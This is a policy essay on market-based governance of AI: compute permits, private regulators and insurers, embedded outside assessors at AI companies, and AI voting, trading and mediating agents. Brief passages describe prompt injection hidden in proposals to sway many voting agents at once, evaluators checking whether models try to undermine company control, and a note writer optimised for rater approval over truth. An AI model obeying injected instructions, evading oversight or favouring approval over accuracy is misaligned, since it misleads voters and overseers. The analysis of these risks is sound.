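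From 2007, German banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and those estimates helped set the risk weights. Supervisors had to approve each model first. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks made these estimates honestly. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so a company might have a loan from one bank whose capital requirement depended on that bank's estimate and a loan from another bank whose requirement did not. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of default in the next year.

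Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected their capital requirement. This reduced the requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 percent, though actual losses on those loans were similar or higher. If the regulator had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for loans under the new system, 76 percent more than they had to hold. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they seem to have known the risks. Banks that were short of capital understated risk the most, and the understatement was larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs.

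The banks' estimates for existing loans stayed about the same when those loans moved to the new system. The largest errors were in loans made after the reform, when a low estimate had become valuable. The models that supervisors had approved were then used for a different purpose, and they became less accurate.

If AI evaluators understated risk by as much as the German banks did, developers would need 76 percent more permits under accurate multipliers. Christoph's evaluators would be independent, which is an improvement on letting companies assess themselves, but they would have less evidence to check their estimates against. German researchers could compare estimates with thousands of actual defaults within a few years, while serious AI disasters are too rare to show whether a developer's multiplier should have been 0.5 or 0.9.

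The German rules also favoured large banks, which could afford the required risk-management systems. Their lending grew about 9 percent relative to lending by banks under the older rules. Large AI developers could gain in the same way if an evaluation costs about the same for companies of any size.

Christoph concludes from banking and carbon markets that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". The German study is consistent with this, because banks under the older system also had to hold capital. It compares a precise rule with a cruder one that was harder to manipulate. That is a reason to start with the same multiplier for everyone, or with two or three broad classes, even though developers would then gain less from improving their safeguards.

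### Thresholds and futures in 2026

Some laws already regulate AI models according to how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and to assess and reduce the risks. A California law that took effect in January 2026 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

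These rules use a compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties. They don't limit how much compute a developer may use, and a developer gains nothing under them by using less unless it falls below the threshold.

Exchanges are meanwhile trying to create a market in compute prices. In August, CME Group (2026), which runs large American futures exchanges, announced two futures contracts that track the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, about a month's use of one chip (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). A developer that will need 100 chips for a month could buy 100 contracts. If the rent then rises by $1 an hour, the developer pays $73,000 more for the chips but gains about $73,000 on the contracts.

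CME planned to start trading on 5 October but did not get approval in time (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). Its chief executive, Terry Duffy, had complained that the betting site Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). By late October, the commission had received more than 100 responses to its general questions about such contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

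Futures could give a permit market a public price and an agreed unit for compute, though they would not restrict anyone's computing. The CFTC's doubts about futures also apply to permits. It notes that companies mostly negotiate compute prices in private, that prices vary greatly by provider and region, and that dominant companies may be able to influence them. Its preliminary view is that compute may not yet be standardised or traded enough to support a futures market.

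### The proposers' replies

Christoph concedes most of the practical difficulties, including over-allocation, doubtful offsets, the problem of defining high-stakes runs and the danger that monitoring becomes government surveillance. He calls them "serious design problems, not reasons to abandon the approach". He proposes permits as one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He thinks a regulator doesn't need to catch every violation if complying costs less than evading. He wants governments to act within two or three years, before AI development becomes even more concentrated.

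That reply is reasonable for problems that regulators can correct as they learn, such as a cap that starts too high. It is less convincing for leakage, since a regulator can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Bornstein and Bedi discuss the objections that regulation slows growth and that national security requires unrestricted AI development. They cite an estimate that regulation lowered economic growth by about 0.8 percent a year between 1980 and 2012, and accept that rules can be especially costly for small companies. They reply that the incentive can be much milder than the export controls under which DeepSeek succeeded. Their scheme also exempts training, which partly meets the security objection. But a mild scheme needs a low permit price, and in their model a low price reduces computing only slightly.

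### Which conditions compute meets

Successful permit markets covered something inspectors could count at a limited number of large sites, and compute clearly meets that condition, provided the law gives inspectors access. Enforcement should also be feasible, since a regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than Gujarat's did. But no public body yet has the power to cap compute, let alone to change a cap as quickly as AI improves. A unit of compute also doesn't do a predictable amount of harm, the market would have few independent buyers, and developers outside the cap are only months behind.

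Having few developers makes inspection easier but weakens the case for trade. The savings in Surat arose because plants' costs differed in ways the regulator did not know. A regulator supervising five developers could negotiate a limit with each, and would avoid the risk that one of them buys up the permits.

Either approach needs records of how much compute each developer uses and for what. Without them, a regulator could easily issue too many permits, as happened in Europe's pilot phase. Requiring developers to report their compute use regularly, with separate figures for training and running models, would help prevent that and would be useful even if no government ever issued a permit.

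## Private regulators and insurance for AI companies

Competent people have to check what AI companies do, whether a government caps their computing power or only asks them to report it. Governments struggle to hire such people, and three proposals would give private firms much of the work.

| Proposal | Who pays whom | What the private firm checks | What the AI company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The AI company must hire a licensed regulator of its choice | Whether the company achieves results set by the government | Compliance with the law |
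| Ball's certification scheme | The AI company may hire a licensed certifier of its choice | Whether the company meets the certifier's safety standards | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Liability insurance | The AI company pays an insurer | Whatever helps to predict claims | Cover for claims, and a lower premium if it is safer |

### Competing regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, first proposed regulatory markets in 2019. In their fuller version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators. Each regulator writes its own detailed rules, monitors its clients and can fine them. Companies can switch regulators, and the government can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

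One of their examples is the risk that someone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon.

1. The government names a date by which developers of leading models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses.
2. An expert group licenses companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins.
3. Each developer picks one of these companies and pays it.
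4. The expert group keeps re-examining the licensed companies and makes its requirements more specific as it learns.

Hadfield and Clark want profit to draw engineers and investors into building better tests. Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on quality, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcome. This works for cars because a government can count accidents, but nobody can count the biological attacks that a good test prevented. The expert group would therefore have to judge quality itself, and a red-teaming company could win customers by being slightly less thorough than its rivals.

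Hadfield and Clark acknowledge the risk that regulators will help their clients cheat. They reply that competitors have a reason to expose one another, and that a government can supervise five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. The second point doesn't apply to the most advanced AI, where there may be fewer developers than regulators. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three companies could not support a competitive market.

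How the government rewards regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to model the problem and warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adjust to how hard regulators were looking and regulators would have little reason to develop better tests. It recommends paying every regulator except those that missed something they should have found, which requires somebody to find what they missed.

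### Protection from lawsuits

The policy researcher Dean Ball built on this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) but made it voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits over injury or damage) when the harm came from a customer's misuse of its model. If a customer used a chatbot for fraud, for example, the victims could sue the customer but not the developer. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of a model.

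Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't have to compensate the victims of telephone fraud. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to set safety standards, because judges and juries without technical expertise would set them one case at a time. Only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with about 85 percent under America's compensation programme for vaccine injuries. But Ball's scheme has no compensation fund, so a victim would get nothing if the fraudster couldn't pay. He suggests milder versions, such as protecting developers only when the damage is below $500 million.

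Ball would have the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, ending the protection of all its clients, so that developers have a reason not to choose the most lenient certifier. Suppose a strict certifier costs $20 million a year and has a 1 percent chance of losing its licence, while a lax one costs $5 million and has a 10 percent chance. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost, including the cost of lawsuits it would face without protection.

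| Cost of losing protection | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $20.5 million | $10 million |
| $500 million | $25 million | $55 million |

The threat therefore works only if lawsuits would be very expensive or the commission acts quickly. But the commission may well hesitate, because revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, including developers that did nothing wrong.

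A California bill, SB 813, took up the idea in 2025. It would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill, which did not become law that year.

### What insurers can price

An insurer that charges risky companies more gives them a reason to become safer. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the wider case for using such incentives alongside regulation. Besides insurance, they discuss audits, the standards that large buyers set for suppliers, and investors' checks before they put money into a company. They express the value of an AI project to a company as

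value = E − λσ

where E is the expected return, σ measures how much the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the company dislikes that uncertainty. With an expected return of $10 million, a σ of $20 million and a λ of 0.2, the project is worth $6 million. If better safeguards halve σ, it is worth $8 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $2 million for them.

The formula leaves out harm to other people unless somebody adds it to the company's costs. A decision market based on an AI company's share price would have the same flaw. No leading AI developer appears to have tried decision markets or token voting.

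Tomei and colleagues illustrate the effect of insurance with commercial property, where rising premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements. Insurers had long records of storm damage to work from. Their example of investor pressure, BP's 2010 oil spill, is less encouraging. BP lost $105 billion in market value after the spill, and investors then demanded more disclosure. But investors had been free to check BP's safety beforehand, and their checks did not prevent the spill.

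Insurers can learn to price common AI failures, such as bad advice to customers, as claims accumulate. Rare disasters are much harder to price. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion. If each company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year, its annual premium has to be at least $100 million. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, $10 million is enough. Five companies would have about a 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years at the higher risk, and a 99.5 percent chance at the lower one. A decade without a disaster would therefore barely help an insurer choose between the two premiums.

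Insurers also rely on claims being mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers cover the losses of a few. Tomei and colleagues note that many industries now build on the same few AI models, so one flaw could cause losses across those industries at once. They suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would spread the loss more widely, but buyers would still have to estimate how likely the disaster was.

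Nuclear power had a similar problem. In 1957 American insurers would together cover only $60 million per accident, so Congress added $500 million of public money and capped total liability at $560 million. The industry later took over most of the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident anywhere in the country, all reactor owners would have to contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, that makes about $16 billion available. Five AI developers paying the same amount each would raise only $800 million, though the largest could afford far more. Congress also had a federal agency license and inspect every reactor rather than leaving safety to the insurers.

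Insurance also conflicts with Ball's scheme. A premium reflects the claims a company might have to pay, so if the law protects developers from claims over misuse, their premiums will no longer depend on how well they prevent it. Ball would reply that liability without clear limits can drive insurers away. In the 1980s, uncertainty about what courts would award left American vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

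### When the inspected company pays the inspector

Hadfield and Clark give two examples of private checks that failed. Credit-rating agencies misjudged risky debt before the 2008 financial crisis, while the law shielded them from liability and no public body supervised them. American aviation officials, who had too little money to supervise Boeing properly, let it certify much of its own work before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that governments must pay for proper oversight of private regulators. A randomised trial in Gujarat shows how much difference it makes who chooses and pays the inspector, which neither of these cases does.

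The state required heavily polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to audits under new rules.

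- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors knew that they might.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the incentives, not just a few dishonest people, had caused the false reports.

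The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. This suggests that honest reports can change behaviour when a regulator has the power to punish violations. The trial introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The state adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

In both regulatory markets and Ball's scheme, the company chooses its inspector and can switch, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Both rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep inspectors honest. To make that threat credible, a government would need something like the trial's repeat measurements. Repeat measurements are harder for AI than for a chimney, because two competent teams can reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Assigning inspectors at random would also be difficult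 while only a few organisations have the necessary skills.

### The assessors of autumn 2026

Two leading AI companies let outside assessors into their offices in autumn 2026. No law required them to, although Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic itself chose METR, along with the research organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria say that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially, though that might still allow it to pay them a fee. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives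 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic soon made heavy use of that power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe what was missing. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withheld little that mattered to the conclusions in an earlier exercise. Deeper access may therefore produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check.

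OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI keeps a good deal of control under the pilot's terms.

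- OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides what they may see.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing power.
- OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if this affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

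Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable.

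Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

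Refusing payment removes one of the conflicts of interest seen in Gujarat, but an assessor may still want the company to invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in 2027, after the six-week pilot, but have not settled the details. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

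Repeat checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has argued that both access and repeatable tests matter. Hugging Face is itself discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic. METR, Apollo and Transluce are studying whether OpenAI's models behave as intended. OpenAI could give two of these groups the same models and records, have them work separately on the same question, and let them publish any disagreements.

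## AI systems as voters, traders and mediators

Some designers want AI systems to take part in collective decisions. AI voters could raise turnout, AI traders could trade in markets that have too few participants, and AI mediators could let thousands of people share one discussion. Most of these uses are still proposals or trials, but software already trades on betting markets and writes more than half of the fact-checking notes that appear on the social network X.

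### Voting agents

The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum and co-inventor of quadratic funding, complained in January 2026 that token voting wears out DAO members and is easy to capture. A month later, according to a news report that MEXC republished, he proposed giving each member a personal AI model, trained on their past messages and stated values, that would vote privately on the thousands of decisions DAOs face. In BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a rival project accepts his diagnosis but wants people to keep voting themselves, with cryptography to protect their ballots.

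Buterin's plan is a proposal. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) mentions a simpler system, the UOMI Network, in which agents cast token holders' votes by preset rules. Preset rules are easier to check than a model's interpretation of a person's values, but they can't cover a proposal nobody foresaw.

The largest test of an AI voter is a simulation in *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), which gave a model 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and asked it to choose the option best for the organisation's long-term growth. The model picked the winning option 92.5 percent of the time, while regular human voters had sided with the winner 76.6 percent of the time. But most of these votes were lopsided, with the winning option taking 94 percent of the voting power on average. In the 156 contests where the winner had 60 percent or less, the model picked the winner only 54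 percent of the time. Token prices rose after about half of the decisions the model favoured, much as they did after the decisions the DAOs made, as expected given that the model and the DAOs nearly always agreed.

Unlike that simulation, which predicts what a group will do, a personal agent has to predict what one person wants, and there is less evidence on this. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, trained models on Brazilians' choices among policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. The models predicted a person's other choices better than assuming that the person supports everything their preferred candidate proposes. That is a weak baseline, since few people agree with a whole manifesto.

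A public trial called Habermolt comes closer to Buterin's idea. An agent interviews its owner, keeps notes on their views and then joins online discussions in their absence. It writes an opinion for the owner and ranks statements that the whole group might accept. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), who built the platform, report in *Habermolt* on 140 discussions with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled one another more than opinions they wrote after interviewing the owner on the topic (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about the owner didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agents fall back on the model's default tendencies when they lack information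 about their owners.

Owners can correct their agents, and Habermolt emails them every week with something to review. Only 8 of 91 owners had revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The power to recall a delegate in liquid democracy has the same weakness.

Agents would almost certainly fix low turnout, since they can vote on every proposal. Whether power would then be less concentrated depends on who supplies the models. Suppose agents vote with 60 percent of a DAO's tokens, and two-thirds of those agents run on one company's model. On any question the owners haven't discussed with their agents, that model's tendencies could determine how 40 percent of all tokens are voted. Few human delegates have had so much influence, and their voting records are public. If the agents' ballots are private, members might not notice when a model update changes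 how the agents vote.

An agent could abstain when it knows too little about its owner's views. Habermolt's agents are supposed to stay out of discussions in that case, and some of the theory on liquid democracy also supports abstaining over delegating. But every abstention reduces the turnout that the agents were meant to provide.

Agents also read text written by people who want their votes. In a prompt-injection attack, someone hides an instruction to the model in ordinary-looking material. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies how such attacks can amplify some views in a discussion and suppress others. If many agents run on the same model, a proposal that manipulates its output could change thousands of votes at once, whereas a misleading speech has to persuade each voter separately.

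### Trading agents

DAO decision markets attract few traders, and experiments on other prediction markets show that a wrong price can last for weeks. AI traders are cheap enough to watch markets that professionals would ignore. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public began letting customers' agents trade on the betting site Kalshi in September 2026. The customer describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and trading starts only after the customer approves them. Because these agents carry out a person's plan and don't form their own opinions, they make the market faster but don't necessarily add knowledge to it.

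AI systems that form their own forecasts have improved quickly. Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots, they trailed by 12 points. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reports similar progress against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024.

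A trader makes money only by knowing something the price doesn't already include, so matching good forecasters isn't enough. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, looked at ForecastBench questions where entrants could see a market price. Of the entrants with enough finished questions to judge, 442 did worse than repeating the price, and none did better by a margin that chance couldn't explain. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was also less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market price still produced more accurate forecasts than the price alone.

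The results with real money conflict. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in January 2026. Eight weeks later the models had lost between 16 and 31 percent on Kalshi, though only about 1 percent on average in a shorter trial on Polymarket. By July, Alexander (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026) had met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes such accounts, although founders whose systems lost everything are less likely to talk about it at a conference. Specially built systems may well outperform the general models tested in January.

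A market should also combine what different traders know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this by giving three AI traders separate clues that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each trader had to infer the others' clues from their trades. The median price of the right answer was almost $1 in the two easier puzzles, 73 cents in a harder one, and 50 cents in the hardest, which is no better than a guess. Newer models did better on the first three puzzles but not on the last. People reach a similar limit in similar experiments.

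Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes. If N traders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as this number of independent forecasters:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.70 among copies of one small model. At that correlation, a group of ten copies is equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, as is a group of a thousand. Ten traders drawn from two model families were equivalent to about 2.3. Training on human preferences, a usual step in making a chatbot helpful, increased the correlation. The questions came from a quiz about common misconceptions, so the correlation was probably higher than it would be on ordinary forecasts.

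Using models from different companies doesn't fully prevent shared errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two sound forecasters who both give an event a 70 percent chance will both look wrong if it doesn't happen. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using questions with definite answers. On one set, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, and more accurate models had more errors in common.

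AI traders could make a thin market busy without making it well informed. Volume on Kalshi and Polymarket doubled between May and July 2026, but Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributes most of the growth to sport. In a decision market, bots that constantly monitor the price might correct manipulation within minutes. But if most of the bots run on the same model, a manipulator who finds an argument that fools it faces little opposition. No published trial seems to have tested either possibility in a market whose price is used to make a decision.

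### Mediators

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, a four-step system that Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024.

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft, and the machine picks one likely to win broad support.
4. Members criticise the draft, and the machine revises it.

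The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators, and that their views moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 percent preferred the AI's statements, where 50 percent would be a tie. That lead is modest, but impressive for a system that can serve any number of groups at once. Independent researchers don't appear to have repeated the experiments, and the main follow-ups share authors with the original study.

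Critics question the machine's goal of consensus as well as its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument that steering people towards consensus may conflict with letting them reason freely. The machine's designers partly answer this in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), suggesting that a statement could set out the group's disagreements and leave the choice to a vote.

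A consensus statement can also be too vague to use. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten Habermolt discussions, with AI models as judges. The statements that best represented the participants scored about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Prompting a model to be specific raised that score to between 3 and 4, but the judges' ratings differed on whether the results still represented the participants well.

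Generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Ariel Procaccia and co-authors proposed in 2023, produces a short list of statements rather than one that everyone can accept. It guarantees each sizeable group a fair share of the list. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 who share a view should have a statement that reflects it, whereas an ordinary vote could give all five places to variations on the majority's opinion. The procedure uses a model to find the statement that a group of 20 would support most strongly, assigns those 20 people to it, sets them aside and repeats this with the rest.

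The proof assumes that the model can always write the best statement for a group and can predict exactly how much each person would like it. Real models do both imperfectly, and a model that predicts some groups' views less accurately than others' would represent those groups less well. Participants would find this hard to detect because they see only the statements the model wrote.

Public input has also shaped an AI system, at least in a trial. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written for its own models. Anthropic trained a small model on the public's version and found it about as capable as one trained on the company's, with less social bias on a standard test. The public's vote was advisory, but the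 company later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3.

### Community Notes

The largest of these systems in use leaves the final choice to people. On X, volunteers propose short notes that correct or explain a post, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software works out who usually disagrees from past ratings, by fitting roughly this equation:

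rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for support that comes from only one side. A note needs a score of about 0.4 to appear. The table shows two invented notes, assuming a baseline of 0.3, viewpoints of −1 and 1, and equally generous raters.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 90, of whom 90 percent find it helpful | 50, of whom 80 percent find it helpful |
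| Right-leaning raters | 10, of whom 10 percent find it helpful | 50, of whom 80 percent find it helpful |
| Support among all raters | 82 percent | 80 percent |
| Note's score | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Result | stays hidden | appears |

A simple count would prefer note A. Recruiting more left-leaning raters would raise its total support further but barely change its score.

The notes that appear are mostly good. Miller, Baxter and colleagues run the system at X. Their paper, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), cites a study that judged 97 percent of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines entirely accurate. Another cited study found that reposts fell by 46 percent once a note was attached.

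Speed and coverage are much weaker. According to research cited in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a note typically appears after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened. Even if the note cut the remaining engagement by 46 percent, the total would fall by only about 9 percent. For 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever appears. Some of those posts don't need one, but the rule also hides accurate notes on subjects where the two sides won't agree about anything.

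In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting AI models write notes while people continued to rate them. X admitted the first AI writer that September. A year later, the number of notes appearing each day was 86 percent higher. X's own AI writer produced 52 percent of the notes that appeared in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60 percent of the time. AI writers and people often succeeded on different posts. Among posts with a successful note, 42 percent had notes only from AI writers and 30 percent only from people. The 86 percent rise has no comparison group, and X is evaluating its own product.

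An outside test had less favorable results. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13 percent of the notes from the researchers' AI writer received a "helpful" rating, compared with 18 percent of human notes. Raters rejected 1 percent of the AI's notes as unhelpful, compared with 4 percent of human notes. The AI's notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which explains at least some of its lower success rate.

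When AI makes notes easy to write, volunteers' attention becomes the scarce resource, because a note needs about ten ratings to succeed. X therefore limits how many notes an AI writer may submit according to its success rate, which counts successful notes minus rejected ones. A writer with a 10 percent rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent may submit 500. X's own AI writer also deletes notes that get poor early ratings, and its notes used only 22 percent of all ratings. Any consultation that accepts AI-written proposals will probably need similar limits.

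X trains its AI note writer to predict what raters will find helpful, which isn't quite the same as what is true. The difference is small as long as raters check the sources. If they begin to trust the notes by habit, the training will favor notes that raters accept without checking, whether or not those notes are true.

### AI-made personas

The Community Notes rule depends on raters being real people, but language models make it easy to create fake users who post, argue and express consistent opinions for years. How much damage fake users do to a rule depends on what the rule counts.

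| Rule | What a crowd of invented people can do |
|---|---|
| One token, one vote | nothing extra |
| One person, one vote | add one vote each |
| Quadratic voting with 100 free credits each | 100 personas cast 1,000 votes on one question, where one person casts 10 |
| Quadratic funding | multiply the match by about 100 when their number grows tenfold, if the sponsor pays in full |
| Liquid democracy | add one vote each, and make a delegate look popular |
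| A fair list of five statements | 25 personas among 100 real people can claim one of the five |
| Community Notes | little from one side, but a lot if they build up rating records on both sides |

Many existing defences look for signs of fake accounts, such as an empty history or, at Gitcoin, a close resemblance to other donors. A person running a hundred personas by hand soon repeats themselves, while a model can give each one a different job, style and set of favourite projects. AI also helps defenders, and *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* cites software that finds clusters of false identities in DAO voting records. But attackers can learn what to avoid from a detector that works. Checks against an outside record, such as the voter roll in Harlem, don't depend on how convincing a persona is.

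Personal voting agents would make detection even harder. At present, a platform can treat automated behaviour as suspicious. If thousands of members let software read proposals and vote on their behalf, an honest member's agent and an attacker's persona will behave in much the same way. The platform would then have to verify that each agent belongs to a different living person. Buterin's proposal needs the same identity check before it can count one vote per person.
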